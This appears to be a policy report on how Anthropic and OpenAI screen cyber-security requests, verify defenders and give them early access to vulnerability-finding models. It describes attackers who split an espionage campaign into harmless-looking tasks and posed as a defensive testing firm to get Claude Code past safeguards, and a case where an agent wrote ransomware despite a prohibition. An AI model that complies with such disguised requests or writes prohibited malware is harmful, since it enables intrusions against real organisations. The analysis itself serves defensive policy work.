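Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their screening in April 2026. Anthropic introduced restrictions with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI extended its monitors for GPT-5.5 to cover large-scale vulnerability research and exploit chaining. Security professionals soon reported blocks on work that seemed harmless.

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent about new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically on events such as saving changes to a project. The service blocked the request and suggested trying an older model if the refusals continued. Helton, who does authorised attack testing, applied for an exemption and received it within days. The agent then wrote ransomware for him, although Anthropic prohibits that even for verified users. His experience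 shows that screening can be too strict and too lenient for the same user within a week, though one person's experience can't establish an error rate.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) says that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported dozens of false positives on its public issue tracker. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) lists some of the tasks that triggered warnings: reviewing how a program stores its passwords and keys, assessing a known flaw in a component, and writing a fuzz harness, which feeds a program unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. In April, OpenAI's outside advisers had specifically recommended that users still be able to get help with harnesses and assessing flaws when working on their own software, on open-source code or in a lab. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be getting classifiers to follow a policy that OpenAI and its advisers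 broadly agree on.

People who reach a model through another company's product can have a harder time getting help. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable because most prompts ended in a block. Anthropic's form directed the developer to Cursor for verification. Cursor replied that it was working on verification and would offer it to enterprise teams first.

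Anthropic deliberately classes bug bounty hunting as high-risk dual use and blocks it on Fable. Many bounty hunters work alone and have no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, now accepts applications from individual hunters and through third-party platforms. But Anthropic still warns that approved users may find some permitted work blocked.

OpenAI had hoped to reduce disruption by checking requests rather than accounts in most cases. Its later guidance for GPT-5.6 still allows extra checks on every request from a flagged account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before that model's launch that its safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and could interrupt long-running tasks or work with no obvious connection to cyber security.

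OpenAI advises blocked users to narrow their request, focus on a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details. This may help honest users, but an attacker can follow the same advice.

These complaints are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does. People whose work goes smoothly have little reason to post about it, and those who switch to another model may never complain to the provider.

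### Attacks split into harmless-looking parts

A provider can learn the most from patterns across requests. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had stopped hackers who were using Claude to write phishing emails and malicious code, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025). Some had tried to get around its safeguards by prompting repeatedly, which a provider can easily notice when the attempts come from one account.

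Three months later, Anthropic described a more serious case, an espionage campaign it had detected in mid-September 2025. It believed with high confidence that the group responsible was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

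The attackers divided the operation into small technical tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. Each task could look reasonable on its own. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, closing accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. Monitoring stopped the campaign, but only after some intrusions had got past the real-time safeguards. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its claims.

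Splitting a task across several requests can get it past a classifier because each request gives only weak evidence of intent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 users is an attacker and that an attacker is three times as likely as a legitimate user to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the probability that the user is an attacker is 0.3%. If the user sends seven different requests, each equally suspicious and independent of the others, the odds rise from 1:999 to 3⁷:999, or a probability of about 69%. A classifier that judges each request separately would estimate 0.3% every time and should let them all through.

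In practice, the requests wouldn't be independent. A penetration tester might send all seven in an afternoon because the job requires them, so the provider would still need to know whether the tester had permission. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts or providers. The ransomware affiliates who used OpenRouter could reach many companies' models through one service, and a provider that received only some of their requests would have had less evidence of what they were doing.

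### Detection without stored records

Under zero data retention, a provider keeps no record of a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, so it cannot look back over earlier requests. Banks, hospitals and software companies may need this arrangement to protect confidential information. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluated each interaction individually.

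In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), an OpenAI executive describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Neither conversation is necessarily alarming by itself. Without records, the provider has to judge each one immediately, and OpenAI applies additional request-level blocks to zero-retention customers.

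Anthropic responded in June 2026 by requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models. Its stated purposes include finding novel attacks, abuse spread over several requests and new jailbreaks, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Another is to reduce false positives, since reviewers can learn from a wrongly blocked request only if they can read it. Retention therefore helps legitimate users somewhat, but it also creates a store of sensitive material that an intruder could steal, possibly including details of flaws a security team hasn't fixed.

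In August, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems compare related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but can't read the conversation. Anthropic plans a similar option that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. It has also exempted some customers from retention.

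Both designs could restore much of the missing context without giving the provider's staff a readable copy of the conversations. They work best when the customer is honest and the problem comes from an employee or a stolen account, because the customer can then investigate. If the customer is a front for attackers, it has no reason to share the conversations, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to cut it off based on an automated warning. To regain access, a wrongly accused customer may have to disclose the confidential work it wanted to protect.

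## Verifying users and lifting blocks for them

A trusted access programme checks users in advance, which gives the provider evidence about them that a prompt can't. Defenders had reason to want one because many faced high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### Differential access

The 2025 paper *Asymmetry by Design* set out the strategy behind these programmes, which it called differential access. The aim is to give defenders an advantage over attackers by shaping who can use advanced cyber AI. The paper objected that developers often decided what to restrict by considering only misuse, and not which defenders could use the same ability safely. Attackers may eventually get that ability anyway, by stealing a model or using an open one just behind the frontier, and defenders who have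 never had it will then be unprepared.

Differential access can take three forms. Under "Promote Access", which suits less dangerous models, a developer opens the model to everyone or encourages defenders to adopt it, perhaps with subsidies. Under "Manage Access", the developer checks who its users are and gives some groups more access than others. Under "Deny by Default", which is for abilities that could do severe damage, only a few chosen defenders get access. The choice depends on what the model can do, how securely a defender would handle it, and how many other people rely on that defender's work. A company that makes an operating system is a good candidate on the last two counts, since its own systems are hard to break into and its patches protect millions of users.

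The paper's sample scheme for managed access has three levels. Major software makers and security vendors get the full model with minimal safeguards. Startups and independent researchers can use it to write a proof-of-concept exploit, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. The ordinary blocks still apply to everyone else.

Managed access resembles banks' know-your-customer checks. A bank confirms a new customer's identity, finds out what the business does, looks harder at risky customers and then watches for payments that don't fit. An AI provider can follow the same steps, but it has worse evidence at the last one. A bank can usually see where the money goes, while an AI provider that receives a request to attack a server doesn't know who owns the server. AI companies have also written most of their own rules for these checks, whereas laws set out much of what banks must check.

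### From application to withdrawal

If the engineer who found a crash in her employer's server software wants her company to join one of these programmes, an administrator applies from the account the staff will use, describes their security work and supplies the company's registration details. A researcher applying alone has to show government identification, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. OpenAI checks individuals through the identity company Persona and considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

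The provider then decides which tier the applicant qualifies for. Approval alone may not lift any blocks, because at both companies an administrator usually has to turn on access for particular staff or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must also switch on the relaxed safeguards for a request. Limiting access this way reduces the harm from mistakes and stolen logins, since colleagues who do no security work keep the ordinary blocks.

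Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. At OpenAI, an individual can also lose access by turning off the required account security. If they turn it back on, OpenAI makes them verify their identity again and reviews their application afresh.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic offered a single level of access, covering its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it introduced three tiers. All three now cover Mythos models as well as Opus and Sonnet, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

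| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real and serious | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
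| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower | None |

The engineer's question about her crash falls under Defense Access. A red team, which imitates attackers to test an organisation's defences, would need the middle tier, Red Team Access. Few organisations need Specialized Access. To qualify for it, even a company that operates a power grid has to explain what it can't do with Red Team Access, and the US government takes part in the review.

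No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also refuses any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Red Team applicants must provide evidence of their work. A company's internal team can show an information-security certificate or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and provide professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can rely on a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can apply if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent client work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent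 source, and a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

The security conditions also become stricter with each tier. Defense customers need multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. They must replace their API keys, the strings that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need phishing-resistant authentication, such as a physical security key, and will no longer be able to use long-lived API keys. Red Team customers already need phishing-resistant authentication, background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on every device.

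Anthropic requires data retention in the programme so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme with zero data retention for their internal work.

An earlier October version of the rules says Anthropic may refuse an organisation if its main business isn't defensive or if Anthropic can't confirm who it is. Anthropic also considers whether the organisation might divert the model's abilities to other uses, and whether a government could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

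### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, with $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure. By May, the program had a more permissive model for a small group and an intermediate level of access for most defenders, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). At the intermediate level, classifiers blocked defenders less often when they analysed malware or checked patches.

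In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme as two tiers of Daybreak, its range of security products. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber variants. As OpenAI released stronger models, it stopped extending Blue's exemptions to all of them. By the end of November, OpenAI applied these rules:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
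| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, although a few have Red as an exception. Independent researchers therefore usually face Astra's ordinary safeguards, under which it completes hardly any requests for proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra's relaxed safeguards to Blue.

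GPT-6 Cyber is even more restricted. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reported that OpenAI first offered it to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity checks and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model. Organisations that use it through the API must also register the internet addresses they will connect from.

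Individuals in Daybreak need a physical security key. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September, then gave existing members until 1 October. A passkey (a cryptographic login that replaces a password) stored on a phone doesn't meet the requirement. A member who loses every login method and recovery key may permanently lose the account. Organisations follow a separate process.

By early September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. It prioritised water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Much of this support is OpenAI's own services,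 so the dollar figure is a poor measure of how much it will improve security.

### What an exemption does to the numbers

In the screening example, the classifier at its middle setting wrongly blocked 19,980 of 999,000 legitimate requests (2%) and missed 50 of 1,000 malicious ones (5%).

Suppose that verified users send 80% of the legitimate requests and that the provider stops blocking them. The classifier then wrongly blocks 2% of the other 199,800 legitimate requests, or 3,996. But attackers may also get hold of verified accounts. If 5% of the malicious requests come through such accounts, all 50 succeed. The classifier also misses 5% of the remaining 950, or about 48, so the total rises to about 98.

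The exemption therefore removes 15,984 false blocks and lets through about 48 more malicious requests, or roughly 340 false blocks avoided for each additional malicious request let through. Switching everyone from the middle classifier setting to the lenient one would avoid only about 120 false blocks per additional malicious request. Verification does better because it relaxes screening for the users least likely to be attackers.

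The provider could also use the exemption to screen unverified users more strictly. With the strict setting (99% and 10%), the results would be:

| Policy | False blocks | Malicious requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Middle setting for everyone | 19,980 | 50 |
| Verified users exempt, middle setting for the rest | 3,996 | About 98 |
| Verified users exempt, strict setting for the rest | 19,980 | About 60 |

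The strict policy produces as many false blocks as the original, but they all affect unverified users, who now have one in ten legitimate requests blocked. It still misses more attacks than the original because stricter screening of unverified users can't stop the 50 malicious requests from verified accounts.

Let *v* be the share of legitimate requests that come from verified users and *w* the share of malicious requests that come through their accounts. Without the exemption, the service makes *F* false blocks and catches *C* malicious requests. With *B* and *H* again as the benefit of helping a defender and the harm of helping an attacker, the exemption is worthwhile when:

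*vFB* > *wCH*

With these figures and harm 50 times as large as the benefit, the exemption is worthwhile if less than about 34% of malicious requests come through verified accounts. If the harm is 1,000 times as large, the limit drops to about 1.7%, so the exemption is not worthwhile at the assumed 5%. This is a good reason to require more evidence from users who want to write exploits than from users who want to analyse malware.

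The result also depends on how many defenders join. If verified users send only 20% of legitimate requests, false blocks fall to 15,984, and most defenders notice little improvement. Attackers will also respond to the policy, since a verified account becomes more valuable when it can do things an ordinary account can't. Neither company removes every block for verified users, so a real exemption would prevent fewer false blocks and let through fewer attacks than this calculation suggests.

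### Intent, permission and insiders

An identity check confirms only who the engineer is. She might still attack a former employer, and even if she means well, she may not have permission to test a particular server. In May, OpenAI wrote that expanding access responsibly would require more confidence about who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

Otherwise, the companies rely heavily on users' promises. OpenAI makes users responsible for obeying its ban on unauthorised tests. Anthropic has red teams confirm that each test is authorised in advance, which is weaker evidence than the authorisation itself. A provider could go further by making customers prove they control a web domain before the model attacks it. This would work for a company's own website, but less well for a test of several connected suppliers or a copy of a product running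 in a laboratory.

A verified identity still makes misuse riskier for the attacker. Someone who has shown a passport can't simply open another account after a ban, and the provider may be able to give investigators a name. This should be a stronger deterrent for an employee with a career to lose than for a state agency that can supply a convincing front company.

Insiders who misuse their access are hard to detect because their jobs give them a legitimate reason for most of what they ask. A penetration tester who requests an exploit may plan to use it on a client who agreed to the test or on someone who didn't. Anthropic's background checks and limits on Red Team seats reduce the number of people who could abuse this access. The employer can probably investigate a suspicious request better than the provider because it knows which clients agreed to tests, but its records don't help if the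 whole company is dishonest.

Verification also can't make up for weak controls on what verified users may do. Helton found this when Anthropic's agent wrote ransomware for him after he received an exemption.

### Stolen accounts

A thief who takes over the engineer's account gets her exemption without passing any check. Passwords and one-time codes are weak protection because a fake login page can collect them and pass them on to the real site. A hardware security key signs a message tied to the real site's address, so the signature is useless elsewhere. The secret that produces the signature never leaves the key.

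Anyone who copies a long-lived API key from a configuration file can use it from another computer, often without the owner noticing. Replacing keys every seven days limits how long a stolen one works. For the December change, Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber access to a list of approved internet addresses, so a thief with a stolen key would also have to connect through the customer's network.

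These measures don't stop malware on the engineer's laptop from using the model after she has logged in, so some thefts will succeed. If one approved organisation in 200 lost control of an account each year, a programme with 2,000 organisations would have about ten cases a year. The provider can at least close a stolen account once it notices the theft.

### Access through other companies' products

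A verified security firm could build a product on the model and sell it to thousands of customers the provider has never checked. Anthropic treats such products according to how much control the customer has over the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can try to steer the model. The risk is much lower when the customer receives only a patch or an alert.

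Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that an approved company offers to customers. In a managed service, the company's staff run the model and review the finished report before the customer receives it. In a constrained product, the customer uses a tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only with Defense Access and data retention. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, and it can remove a company that serves customers without approval.

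OpenAI bans its Daybreak users from reselling access or putting it into products for customers, and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Its partners had announced more than 35 products and services by September. Most small businesses will probably benefit through products like these, since a dentist's office is more likely to buy a security product than to apply for access to a model.

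Restricting the output doesn't remove all of the risk. A scanner that finds and repairs flaws also shows its user where they are, which helps an attacker who submits somebody else's code. Anyone can download the code of an open-source project, so having a copy doesn't prove that the customer maintains it. An attacker would still have to write the exploit, perhaps with an open-weight model.

Secret resale is harder to control. Illegal API resellers already supply attackers, and a reseller with verified access could charge more. The provider would have to look for signs such as a small company testing dozens of unrelated targets, but a successful testing firm also does this.

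### Defenders who do not qualify

*Asymmetry by Design* warned that tiers could widen the gap between well-funded defenders and everyone else. It pointed to water utilities, schools and hospitals, which are frequent targets and may be unable to afford even basic protection. Both programmes' rules favour organisations that already have good security. A large bank has certified testers, managed devices and a compliance department, while a two-person consultancy may have to buy or build much of this before it earns anything from the access.

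Individuals can't apply for the top tiers, however skilled they are. This excludes many people who find serious flaws for a living, including independent bug bounty hunters who need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. The providers have some reason to be cautious, since a person working alone has no colleagues to notice misuse and no employer to investigate it. But the rule is based on people's employment rather than their record, and a researcher with ten years of published vulnerabilities may be easier to trust than a new employee at an approved firm.

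An applicant's country also affects access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. Anthropic's concern about governments that can compel access applies even to honest applicants. A hospital in such a country may run the same software as a hospital in London, and attackers can use the same flaws against it. If its defenders are refused access, open-weight models are the obvious alternative.

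The wait for approval can also exclude people. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, which is quick for planned work, but a company that has just found an intruder may need access sooner. Companies would benefit from applying before they need access, though many won't know they'll need it.

Subsidies help with cost. Besides its $1 billion commitment, OpenAI offered states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems up to $1 million in API credits, Daybreak access and technical help. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. But subsidies don't determine who is eligible for access, and applying to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* scheme guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. A defender with no security staff also needs someone to install the patches.

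### Companies as judges of legitimacy

Access to models is now a source of competitive advantage in cyber security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A testing firm with the strongest model may work faster than a rival that failed verification. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security products, so they may be judging companies that compete with them. This is a problem even if both act in good faith, because a rejected firm can't easily tell whether the reason was safety or business.

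The two companies also disagree about who counts as a defender. OpenAI includes defence and law enforcement organisations among its Daybreak users, while Anthropic is more cautious about companies that mainly serve such customers, so the same police contractor could pass one company's review and fail the other's.

Applicants have few ways to challenge a mistake. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. OpenAI has also had to correct a technical fault in its verification process, and it removed access from the individuals affected. It apologised and invited them to apply again under the current rules, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed explanation would help an attacker improve a false application, but a reviewer outside the team that made the decision could check such cases without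 publishing the tests.

### The dispute over Daybreak data

In late October 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would start using sessions on their personal accounts to improve its models. *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the starting date as 29 November. OpenAI wrote in its email that the change would apply even to people who had turned off the setting that shares their data for training. The change did not affect business and enterprise accounts or existing zero-data-retention arrangements.

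Members had particular reason to object because the programme had previously protected this data by default. OpenAI required them to use its Advanced Account Security, which automatically turned off sharing for training. Their sessions could contain details of unfixed flaws, often in clients' software. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't let another company train on that material. CyberScoop reported that some researchers also feared OpenAI would use their work to build products that competed with their businesses.

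OpenAI sent a second email promising a way to opt out. Cornelißen noted that members would have to find and use the new control to keep a protection that had been automatic. For safety purposes, OpenAI could still use conversations flagged in a safety review.

On 5 November, Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, told CyberScoop that members could continue to opt out of training. He said the company had meant to explain that it might use data from high-risk activity to prevent abuse, and that it was not trying to train on defenders' work. But the original email gave the purpose as improving OpenAI's models, "including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse", which would also allow training for other purposes.

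A provider needs separate permissions to monitor users' conversations and to train models on them. To detect a stolen account, it may have to keep conversations for a time and let a reviewer read some of them, but it can then delete them. Training can leave traces of the conversations in a model that other people use, and the provider can't easily remove those traces. A defender might reasonably accept monitoring in exchange for fewer blocks but refuse training. If a programme requires both, defenders with the most sensitive work have the strongest reason not to join.

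## Giving defenders a model before everyone else

Besides verifying who may use a model, a developer has to decide when each group gets it. A head start gives selected defenders a model before the public gets it, so that they can repair software before attackers have a comparable one. When OpenAI warned that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level, it said that advanced models should help defenders find and address vulnerabilities before attackers do.

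Suppose the engineer's company gets a strong model in April and criminals get an equally good one in September. The company has five months to search its server software for flaws, confirm the ones the model finds, write patches and persuade customers to install them. Criminals can't use a flaw against a customer who installed the patch for it in August. But if the company found a flaw in April and still hasn't fixed it in September, its customers are no safer than if it had never looked, and criminals could learn about the flaw by stealing the company's report.

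The developer decides when a head start begins, but a competitor may end it by publishing a similar model with weaker controls. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models, which is a rough guide to how long defenders have.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of companies and nonprofits access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

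The named partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the device maker Apple, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was longer than it appears from the public dates.

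Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits let partners search for flaws and draft patches for free, but they don't pay volunteers to review the results.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water and healthcare organisations in the group, as well as software suppliers. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. On 10 June, two months after the launch, Hale reported in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) that BT was the first UK firm to join publicly.

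Anthropic discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials before the launch and consulted the US government about the expansion. In October, it moved the existing partners into the top tier of its verification programme.

The head start was shorter than Anthropic had expected. On 2 June, it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later, and by the end of September Fasano and colleagues wrote that "those models have now arrived". Anthropic's prediction was about many companies and Z.ai is a single company, but attackers need only one such model.

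### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

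Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that its disclosure policy allowed for a fix, some maintainers had probably issued patches without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

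The published counts rose sharply in the autumn. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own open-source scans had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high.

Only some partners answered the survey that produced the count of 129,000, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high if the partners who found the most were also the most likely to reply. The count also measures discovery, so it could keep growing without the software people use becoming any harder to attack. Two days after publishing the count, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

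Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's statements with its public ledger of open-source findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

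Glasswing has produced more than the 217 fixes that Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presented as the result of the whole project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

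The total of 37,966 "candidates" is also a poor basis for a repair rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. In the ledger, a "duplicate" is a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the more than 1,600 duplicates don't support VulnCheck's inference that other people found the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them.

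There is better evidence that delay matters. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) identified 18 findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. He also found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Overstated ratings waste time because maintainers put aside other work for minor flaws.

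In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202, a difference Garrity couldn't reconcile. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a newer tally of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed patches. This tally appears to leave out unchecked candidates, so it is probably the most useful one for estimating how quickly open-source projects fix vulnerabilities.

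| What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws Mozilla found in Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 100% |
| Serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Open-source flaws in the tally EconoTimes reported | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| All candidates in the ledger on 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

Mozilla controls Firefox's code and can assign its own staff to fix it, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers who have to receive, understand and accept a stranger's report. Companies that used Anthropic's scanner, Claude Security, on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although some of these may be much less serious than exploitable flaws.

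VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could attribute to Anthropic, and questioned whether the flaws were as dangerous as Anthropic had suggested. The number may be low because the flaws were of little use to attackers, or because defenders fixed them in time, which was the purpose of the project. Attackers may also have used some without anyone noticing.

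### How many flaws remain when attackers catch up

Suppose defenders start with 1,000 flaws and fix half of those remaining every 90 days. After *t* days, the number left is:

1,000 × 0.5^(*t*/90)

If attackers get a comparable model after 120 days, about 397 flaws remain. If it takes them 210 days, about 198 remain. Without a head start for defenders, attackers could search for all 1,000 from the first day.

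Faster repairs can be worth more than a longer head start. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every 45 days, about 157 would be left after 120 days, compared with 198 after 210 days at the slower rate. A developer can pay people to review reports and test patches, but it can't make its competitors wait another three months.

Finding flaws quickly helps little if nobody has time to check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws in open-source software but had people review only about 6,000. If the 1,000 flaws in the example waited 60 days for review before repairs began at the original rate, about 630 would remain after 120 days and about 315 after 210 days.

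The rate of half every 90 days is invented, and open-source projects have probably been much slower. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the 5,087 flaws in the latest tally. If they had known about the flaws for 90 days on average, which is a guess, they would need about 470 days to fix half of them. At that rate, about 839 of the 1,000 flaws would remain after 120 days and 735 after 210. If they had known for only 45 days on average, about 700 would remain after 120 days and 540 after 210. The true rate could be somewhat faster, since maintainers may have issued some patches without announcing them.

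In May, Anthropic reported a much more encouraging average of two weeks for maintainers to patch a serious bug. At that speed, almost none of the 1,000 flaws would remain unpatched after 120 days. But maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws at the time, so the average probably covers only bugs that already had patches. It would then leave out the slowest repairs, which matter most when a head start ends.

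Users also have to install the patches. Suppose that maintainers again fix half of the remaining flaws every 90 days and that, once a patch is out, half of the machines still without it install it every 30 days. The average number of flaws still open on a machine that runs all of this software is then:

1,000 × [1.5 × 0.5^(*t*/90) − 0.5 × 0.5^(*t*/30)]

| Assumption | Open after 120 days | Open after 210 days |
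|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining flaws fixed every 90 days, with instant installation | 397 | 198 |
| The same repair rate after a 60-day wait for review | 630 | 315 |
| The same repair rate without the wait, but slow installation | 564 | 294 |
| Repair rate estimated from the open-source tally, with instant installation | 839 | 735 |

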